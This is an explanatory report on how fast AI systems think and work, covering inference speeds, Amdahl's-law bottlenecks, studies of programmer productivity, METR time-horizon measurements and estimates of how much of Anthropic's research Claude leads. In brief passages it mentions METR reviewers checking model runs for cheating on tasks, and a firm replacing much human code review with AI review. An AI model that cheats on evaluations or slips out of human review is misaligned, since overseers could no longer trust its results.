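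Davies and colleagues conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens a second, about 1,200 times human speed, will take smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms. The Taalas chip runs a small Llama model at 17,000 tokens a second by building the weights into its circuits, which heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes as "casting the model into silicon". The company also compressed the weights heavily, to 3 and 6 bits each. Willison suspects that turning a new model into a chip takes a long time, which would be a serious drawback when the best model changes every few months.

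In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern argues that no law of nature limits AI to the speed of human thought. Gwern cites a demonstration in which Cerebras chips ran a 70-billion-weight model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds, then lists ten ways to reduce that time. They include programming languages that need fewer tokens, shorter reasoning, smaller models trained to imitate large ones, higher clock speeds, weights built into the chip, and computing with light. Gwern "wouldn't be surprised" if all ten together cut the time to about 10 milliseconds, which would be 150 times faster.

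The point about physics seems right, since none of the limits above depends on the speed of neurons. But the 10-millisecond figure is a guess and gives little information about 2027 or 2028. Several of the ten methods also shrink the model or fix it permanently in hardware, which may weaken a developer's strongest model.

### How many copies could a developer run?

A company that has trained a model already owns enough chips to run a great many copies. Training on a token takes a forward pass through the model and a backward pass, which needs about twice as much computing. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, so training on one token takes about as much computing as writing three. Steinhardt calculates that the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 was enough to write 900 billion tokens, which would take a person thinking at 500 tokens a minute 3,400 years.

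Steinhardt estimated that the computation used to train a 2030 model could instead do 1.8 million years of human thinking, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If the training took 1.2 years, the same chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at 5 times human speed. With k = 5, they could run 2,400 copies at 125 times human speed instead of the 300,000. Steinhardt also imagined 1.8 million copies each doing a year's work in 2.4 months, but this would take about six times as many chips as the training did.

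These numbers are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that chips are as efficient when a model writes as when it is trained. Erdil found that chips use a fifth to a third as much of their computing power when a model writes as when it processes a text all at once, as it does in training. This would reduce the 1.5 million copies to between 300,000 and 500,000.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate covers the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that NVIDIA had sold in two product lines by the end of 2025, and assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6 at 35 or more tokens a second per user. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000, because they have to read stored data about the whole text to produce each new token. That output would equal between 60 million and 2.4 billion copies of the model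 working at human speed.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At Epoch AI's rates, a million copies at 10 times human speed would need at least 14,000 chips with the shorter texts and 570,000 with the longer ones. At 100 times human speed with the longer texts, they would need at least 5.7 million chips, more than the 3.4 million in the estimate, even without counting the throughput lost by making each copy faster. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, so even this may become possible. But for the next few years, a developer will probably have to choose between millions of copies and the highest speeds, at least for work with long texts.

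### When is speed worth more than copies?

The last few percent of a model's possible speed is so expensive that few buyers would pay for it. In one of Davies and colleagues' calculations, 128 chips run a single copy of a 70-billion-weight model at 2,059 tokens a second. At 1,913 tokens a second, about 7% slower, the same chips can run many copies and produce nearly 30 times as much text for the same electricity. Most of the time per token is fixed delay at these speeds, so extra copies hardly slow one another down.

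Customers seem to value speed highly at speeds well below that limit. Erdil assumed that a token's value to a buyer rises with a power of the speed, and found that a power of about 3 best explained the speeds and prices on offer in 2024. Such a buyer would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed. Under Steinhardt's trade, the same buyer would always want more speed, because value would rise by k⁶ while the price rose only by k. Companies sold nothing of the kind, which is further evidence that delays were the limit. But the power of 3 comes from a market in which 100 tokens a second was fast, and buyers may value the step from 1,000 to 2,000 much less.

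A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second is probably fast enough for a person reading its answers, since *SiFAR* puts human reading speed at 4 to 7 tokens a second. An agent that writes code, tests it and uses the result to decide what to write next can benefit from much higher speeds. If it needs 200 such rounds and writes 1,500 tokens in each, the writing takes 50 minutes at 100 tokens a second and 5 minutes at 1,000. Ten slower copies couldn't shorten the job, because each round depends on the one before, but they would be the cheaper choice for checking 200 unrelated files.

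Speed matters most when the first to act wins. Gwern's examples are high-frequency trading, where a firm that is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades, and a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors because it sees its opponent's move and responds in time. In such contests, a fast but mediocre system can beat a slower, more intelligent one. NVIDIA expects some customers to pay a great deal for speed. In its projections for the NVIDIA Groq racks, the two most expensive services cost $45 and $150 per million tokens. Both run a model with two trillion weights on equally long texts, so the higher price is presumably for faster writing.

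## Does faster thinking mean faster work?

If a model does the thinking in a project 100 times faster than a person, the project will finish 100 times sooner only if it is all thinking. Most projects also involve waiting for a test to run, a part to arrive or a manager to decide. A step that takes as long as before is a bottleneck, because it limits how fast the project can finish.

Amdahl's law gives the size of the limit. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, but it applies to any job. If a share p of the job becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

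1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and 90 of them are spent thinking. A model that thinks 100 times faster does that thinking in 54 minutes. The other ten hours of work take as long as before, so the job takes 10.9 hours and is 9.2 times faster. If the model thinks 1,000 times faster, the thinking takes about five minutes and the job is 9.9 times faster, close to the limit of ten times that would apply even if the thinking took no time.

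| Share of the job that speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

A model that thinks 200 times faster than a person can finish a job 100 times faster only if the parts it can't speed up take no more than 0.5% of the original time, or 12 minutes in a 40-hour week. Mathematics may come close to this, since a proof needs no laboratory. In ordinary programming, those parts take up much more of the time. In Martin Alderson's example, the agent spends 25 of every 65 seconds waiting for software or for a person, so even a model that wrote instantly would finish only 2.6 times faster.

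### What stays slow

In AI research, the slow parts are mainly experiments and training runs, which occupy chips for hours or months however quickly somebody thought of them. Other fields have their own slow parts, and Amodei tried to list them in general terms in *Machines of Loving Grace*, using an idea from economics. Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, a project may already have all the intelligence it can use and be limited by something else.

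Amodei names five such things, and the most important for speed is the pace of the outside world. It is the main reason he doubts that biology could make a century of progress in a year, and it means that a project such as developing a cancer cure may take a minimum amount of time that more intelligence can't reduce.

Missing data can also stop a project. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that already work, and Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples. Finally, physics limits how many transistors fit on a chip.

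Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar view of AI scientists. They expect physical resources and the testing of ideas to limit such systems more than any shortage of promising ideas, according to *Import AI 475*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2026). AI systems can already do some laboratory work. Clark also describes SciUniverse, a test with 92 tasks in a largely automated laboratory, such as preparing samples and running instruments. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.3% of them, more than any other model. Automating these tasks saves technicians some time but doesn't speed up the chemical reactions themselves.

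Amodei forecasts that biology will progress about ten times faster than usual. Amdahl's law would give the same figure if roughly a tenth of the work stayed at its usual speed. Amodei reached the number by judgement rather than by this formula, so the match only suggests that the two are compatible.

### Ways around a slow step

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job, but a fast worker can change the job. In the example above, ten of the 100 hours were slow. If better planning made half of the experiments unnecessary, five slow hours would remain, and a model thinking 100 times faster would finish the job 17 times faster instead of 9. If simulation replaced most of the remaining experiments and left only two slow hours, it would finish 34 times faster. When thinking takes so little time, it makes sense to do a great deal of it to avoid an hour in the laboratory.

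Amodei expects this to happen gradually. At first the other factors greatly limit what intelligence can achieve, but over time intelligence makes it possible to work around them, though never around physical laws. For example, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they used to learn from live animals, or redesign clinical trials to take less time.

Amodei's best evidence is that biologists have often had everything they needed for a discovery except the idea. By his account, more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Few researchers make these discoveries, and the same people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than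 the number of experiments. Amodei thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could happen ten or more times as often. The CRISPR example is persuasive about that one delay, but it relies on hindsight. Researchers in the 1980s would also have had many ideas that looked as good and led nowhere, and finding out which were which would have taken laboratory time.

Fast workers can also run more tasks side by side. Somebody who waits a day for each experiment can start ten at once and get ten results a day, if none depends on another. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when all the steps it builds on are complete. Extra agents help only when several steps are ready at the same time. If a task has 100 equally long steps and the longest chain of dependent steps has 20, no number of agents can finish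 it more than five times as fast as one agent. A faster model can, because it shortens every thinking step in the chain.

Whole fields of research may have a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that people who forecast explosive progress from automated research usually look at how fast the supply of research effort will grow. It says they also need to know how much of that effort a field can use at once, and how quickly that amount increases. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce explosive technological progress, but considers the usual argument for when this will happen incomplete.

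### What AI has done to programmers' output

Programming is a good place to measure bottlenecks, because programmers have used AI more heavily than most people and their tools record nearly everything they do.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, with 16 developers in the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

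METR started the second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. They now needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so either group might have gained nothing.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because by then 30% to 50% of developers were keeping some tasks out of the trial that they did not want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, so they could not easily tell how long each task had taken. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the tools of late 2026, but the second trial doesn't give a reliable number to replace it.

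Other methods give higher numbers. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of seven METR employees working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By this measure, Claude Code made tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster, depending on the employee. But the estimate covers only the tasks that employees chose to give to Claude Code, and the times without AI are a model's guesses.

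People also use the time they save for work that matters less. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, asking how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was three times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in a fraction of the usual time, although the project hardly needed one. Even the figures for value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR was able to review public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

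*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of a bottleneck. It tracks 802 developers at one software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed. The firm put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools. An active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not simply cutting their work into smaller pieces.

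He and his colleagues could not attribute all of this increase to AI. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By that comparison, AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so it could have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI. The gain was much larger in newer projects (44%) than in those begun before 2022 (12%, which could be due to chance).

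The firm's pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The firm dealt with this by relying more on AI tools, which reviewed about 19% of pull requests before and 84% by the end. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from 39% to 21%.

This supports both Amdahl's law and the reply to it. Human checking became the slow step, but within months the firm had found a way around much of it. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes than before, which suggests quality didn't collapse. However, that measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain later.

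The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), looked beyond the writing of code to how much software people released. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: automatic completion of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until the task is finished.

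| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer told MIT's Sloan business school that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. Yet the 180% rise in commits led to only a 30% rise in releases. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up a quarter of the work 17-fold would raise total output by about the same 30%. This comparison is rough because lines of code don't measure time, and AI often uses more lines than a person would.

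Customers gained even less. Developers published more new apps on four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, but total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or users need time to find them. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

These studies measure people working with AI, whereas the forecast is about AI working without them. Much of the delay that He, Demirer and their colleagues found came from people reviewing and coordinating. That delay would disappear if AI could do those jobs well enough for people to hand them over, but faster models alone would not remove it. The estimates are therefore of little use for predicting how fast a fully autonomous system could work. They are much more useful for explaining why faster models have so far changed the pace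 of work much less than their writing speeds would suggest.

### What eight times more code says about research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out from this how much more research they were doing. Kwa wanted to find the labour uplift, which is how many times more a worker produces with AI than without it.

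The simplest version of the calculation uses a standard formula from economics, in which

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of researchers' time spent on coding before AI. Kwa took it to be half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

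This formula assumes that code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure how far it can do so with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values they are like butter and margarine. If AI makes an hour of coding g times more productive, the general formula for the uplift is

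uplift = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

When σ = 0, this becomes Amdahl's law, where β is the share that speeds up and g is the speedup. Amdahl's law is the most pessimistic case, in which nothing can make up for the slow part.

Knowing only that an hour of coding has become eight times more productive is not enough to say much about the uplift, as the second column below shows. Kwa pointed out that the amount of code people produce is more informative, because it also reflects how they choose to spend their time.

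| σ | Uplift if an hour of coding yields 8 times as much | Coding speedup needed for 8 times as much code in total | Share of time then spent coding | Uplift given 8 times as much code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 |

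If code is of little use without other work, researchers will shift their time to that other work, and producing eight times as much code will require AI to have made coding enormously faster. A modest speedup is enough if code is a good substitute for other work, because researchers will then spend almost all their time coding. The uplift is a little under three in both cases. Kwa also infers that σ is at least 0.5, because it is hard to believe that coding has become more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17% of their time on it.

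This conflicts with Demirer and colleagues, who estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. With that value, Kwa's formulas would require coding to be about 270 times faster and to take up less than 2% of researchers' time. Both elasticities could be right, because they describe somewhat different things. One concerns successive stages in releasing software, and the other concerns the mix of activities in research. Alternatively, σ may be low at Anthropic, and people there may write a lot of code that isn't worth writing.

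Kwa takes this possibility seriously. The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa also gives examples of barely useful code from METR, such as a tool that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. If AI mainly speeds up the less important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same purpose, the estimate falls to about 2.

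Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. Their doubts seem reasonable, because a few ordinary corrections change the answer. If AI code were 1.5 times as wordy as human code, and half of what remained after correcting for that were nearly worthless, the real increase in code would be 2.7-fold and the uplift only 1.6. However, Kwa also assumed that AI helps only with code, which is surely too pessimistic. An uplift of around two, perhaps somewhat more, fits this evidence and METR's survey. Research as a whole would speed up by less, since it also depends on computing power.

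### Do a million agents make a superintelligence?

A company that can't make its models much faster can run more of them. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this mostly adds speed, because many agents can solve many problems sooner. Naam argues that it adds much less intelligence, defined as the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments Naam reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make one breakthrough after another on the hardest problems.

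Naam also points out that each OpenAI researcher's use of tokens grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each one ran rose by only about 60%. This illustrates a bottleneck well, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence. Experiments need chips and time, which extra tokens don't supply, and the count doesn't measure whether the experiments got better.

The best reply comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose analysis, summarised by Clark, compares swarms (groups of agents working on one problem) with a single agent that thinks for longer. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well, so each used about half as many. Since they worked at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. In general, having ten times as many agents helped as much as letting one agent use three to five times as many tokens. Ord had hoped for a lower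 figure, because a high one makes an intelligence explosion more likely, in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement makes the next come sooner.

If that rate held up to a million agents, they would do as well as one agent using 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens as each of them. A swarm that worked for a day would match a single agent that worked for 2 to 43 years, though the swarm would waste most of its tokens. Extrapolating from small swarms to a million agents is not very reliable. Even if the estimate were right, it wouldn't refute Naam, because the question would then be whether today's models could solve the hardest problems if they had decades to think, and Naam believes that the returns to thinking time also diminish steeply.

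The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, writes in his introduction that many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A swarm has therefore succeeded on at least one very hard problem, though this doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed and how much the quality of the model did. Smith also doubts that the limits of swarms matter much while the underlying models keep improving steadily. For the forecast, this seems right, because Naam's argument is about many copies of today's models, whereas the 300,000 copies in *AI 2027* are each better at AI research than any human.

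## How long can AI systems work without human direction?

A fast system saves little time if somebody has to step in every few minutes, so the forecast also depends on how large a job AI can finish alone. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

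### How METR measures a time horizon

The version of the test that METR used until the autumn of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the other times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data in *On the estimation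 and validity of AI time horizons* and noted that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR used a figure from an expert instead.

The models then attempt each task six to eight times without human help, up to a limit on time and tokens, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

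probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and METR chooses h and β to fit the curve to the results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. With a larger β, the probability of success falls faster as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours. The 80% horizon is much shorter, a little over an hour, judging by figures that METR (2026) gave in a March analysis of its own method. If it is 72 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon, then β is about 0.6 and the curve predicts these success rates:

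| Time a person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 21 seconds | 99% |
| 19 minutes | 90% |
| 72 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The top and bottom rows are the least reliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Its test also has no tasks as long as 40 hours.

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They can often write a program in one go, and they need to look up less. Opus 4.6 would finish a 12-hour task in three hours if it worked at four times human speed. Models can write much faster than that, at 10 to 100 times human speed.

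Doing many short tasks doesn't give a model a long time horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### From four minutes to 16 hours

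| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Between 2019 and 2024, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon doubled about seven and a half times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or once every 4.7 months. It doubled more than twice in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and METR enlarged its set of tasks in between.

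The figure for Mythos is a lower bound. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR published the result in May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of METR's tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, so a model that passes most of the longest ones could have a horizon of 20 hours or 100.

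Near that limit, small choices in the analysis can change the estimates a lot. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public would have reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. As a test, METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its record had improved, because the fitted curve became steeper.

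On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than its earlier tasks, as well as more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart.

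Both kinds of new task are hard to score. Timing several people on a job that takes weeks is expensive, and estimating the time instead is imprecise. In METR's March analysis, four out of five estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, so a task that METR puts at 100 hours could take 25 hours or 400. People have to judge the results of open-ended work because there is no program to score it.

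The models did badly on that work. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is likely in part because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so models may be improving fastest at the tasks that are easiest to measure. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called the more creative tests a welcome change and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

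### Where the trend leads

Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and 7 times to reach a working year (about 2,000 hours). The table shows when it would reach each length under three doubling times: a fast 105 days, the four months reported for METR's chart, and the seven months seen from 2019 to 2024. The last two columns assume that the 80% horizon stays at a tenth of the 50% horizon, as with Opus 4.6. METR has found very similar trends for the two horizons.

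| Doubling time | Work-month at 50% | Work-year at 50% | Work-month at 80% | Work-year at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 days | March 2027 | March 2028 | February 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | June 2028 | August 2029 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 | February 2030 | March 2032 |

With either of the faster trends, models would complete half of all year-long software tasks in 2028, which is why so many forecasts name 2027 or 2028. The horizon grows elevenfold a year if it doubles every 105 days, but only about threefold if it doubles every seven months. In early December 2026, the horizon would be about 92 hours on the fast trend and about 38 hours on the slow one. METR could not tell these apart with its old set of tasks.

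The uncertainty about Mythos shifts the forecast dates by only months, because halving the starting horizon delays them by one doubling time. With a doubling time of 105 days, starting from 8.5 hours instead of 16 would move the forecast date for a one-work-year horizon from March to June 2028. Starting from 55 hours would bring it forward to September 2027.

Errors in the human times have a similarly small effect on the dates. METR thinks its longest tasks are probably shorter than it recorded, and that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by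 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Over seven doublings of 105 days each, a 10% change would move the date by about ten weeks.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's most skilled participants did its hardest tasks. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR estimated.

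### Does a long horizon mean autonomy?

The trend is therefore better supported than any single measurement. It is much less clear what a horizon of a month or a year would allow a company to do.

A worker who failed at half of their projects would need close supervision. Letting an AI system try again helps less than the 50% figure suggests, because the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on 88% of them. With the pattern METR found, and an even chance on the mixed third, that figure drops to 63%. Even with unlimited attempts, GPT-5 would succeed on only about two thirds of the tasks.

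METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so that they are fair to people and models new to them. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project. An experienced employee might finish the equivalent of a 12-hour task much sooner, and a model that replaced this employee would need the same knowledge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when it assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but expects the horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

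Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap makes extrapolations of METR's trend badly misleading. Naam compared those extrapolations with figures on research inside two companies, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Google's documentation for a Gemini model. Naam's extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. OpenAI's estimate must therefore be about 12 minutes.

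The criticism is serious, but 133-fold overstates the gap. Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from a general index of AI ability, and the figure is far above METR's own trend. If Mythos had an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours in March, a tenth of its 50% horizon, a doubling time of 105 days would have brought the 80% horizon to about 5 hours by September. The gap would then be about 25-fold. Naam's other comparison, which matches the estimates to the models OpenAI was using, gives a 33-fold gap. Either gap would take about five doublings to close, or roughly a year and a half at 105 days each, if horizons on real work grew as quickly as METR's. Naam argues they are growing much more slowly.

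Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives a reason to think that skill at well-defined problems may be enough, at least in AI research. In mathematics, a proof often matters less than the new ideas it leads to. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or a model smarter, which they can test. Patel therefore expects this skill to be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. This seems right for much of the work, but someone still has to choose which methods deserve an expensive test and decide what counts as smarter. That job includes designing tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful.

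Longer tasks may also differ in kind from those that METR has timed. Nguyen and Fithian found that each doubling of the time a task takes people mostly makes it harder for AI by the same amount, but between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length adds very little difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth after GPT-4 was in this easier range, but the growth since GPT-5 was not, because GPT-5's horizon was already past two hours.

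Nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for tasks longer than 30 hours, so the dates in the table depend on a relationship that METR has not been able to check at those lengths. Year-long projects might be hardly more difficult for AI than month-long ones if both consist of the same kinds of steps. They might also be much harder, because a poor decision in the first week can spoil the work that follows and go unnoticed for months.

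Forecasters have not agreed how long a time horizon would count as full autonomy. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses METR's series in a model that forecasts, among other things, an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo used to think this would take an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered the requirement to one year in April 2026 because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. The requirement is Kokotajlo's judgement rather than a measurement, and it applies only to coding. Running a research programme or a company without human direction could require a longer horizon, or abilities that METR's tasks don't test.

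### How much of its research does Anthropic leave to Claude?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) measures autonomy differently, by estimating how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task with no human involvement. At the levels in between, AI assists people, then collaborates with them, and then leads.

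At AL4, AI "leads" a task, which means it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run became unstable, and Claude would choose the tests, run them and report the cause. The researcher still decides that the question is worth answering. This is close to Amodei's idea of autonomy, where a person sets the task and remains available for questions, but it falls short of Aguirre's.

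By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company took about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories, some of them subdivisions of others. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much of it they left to AI. A separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

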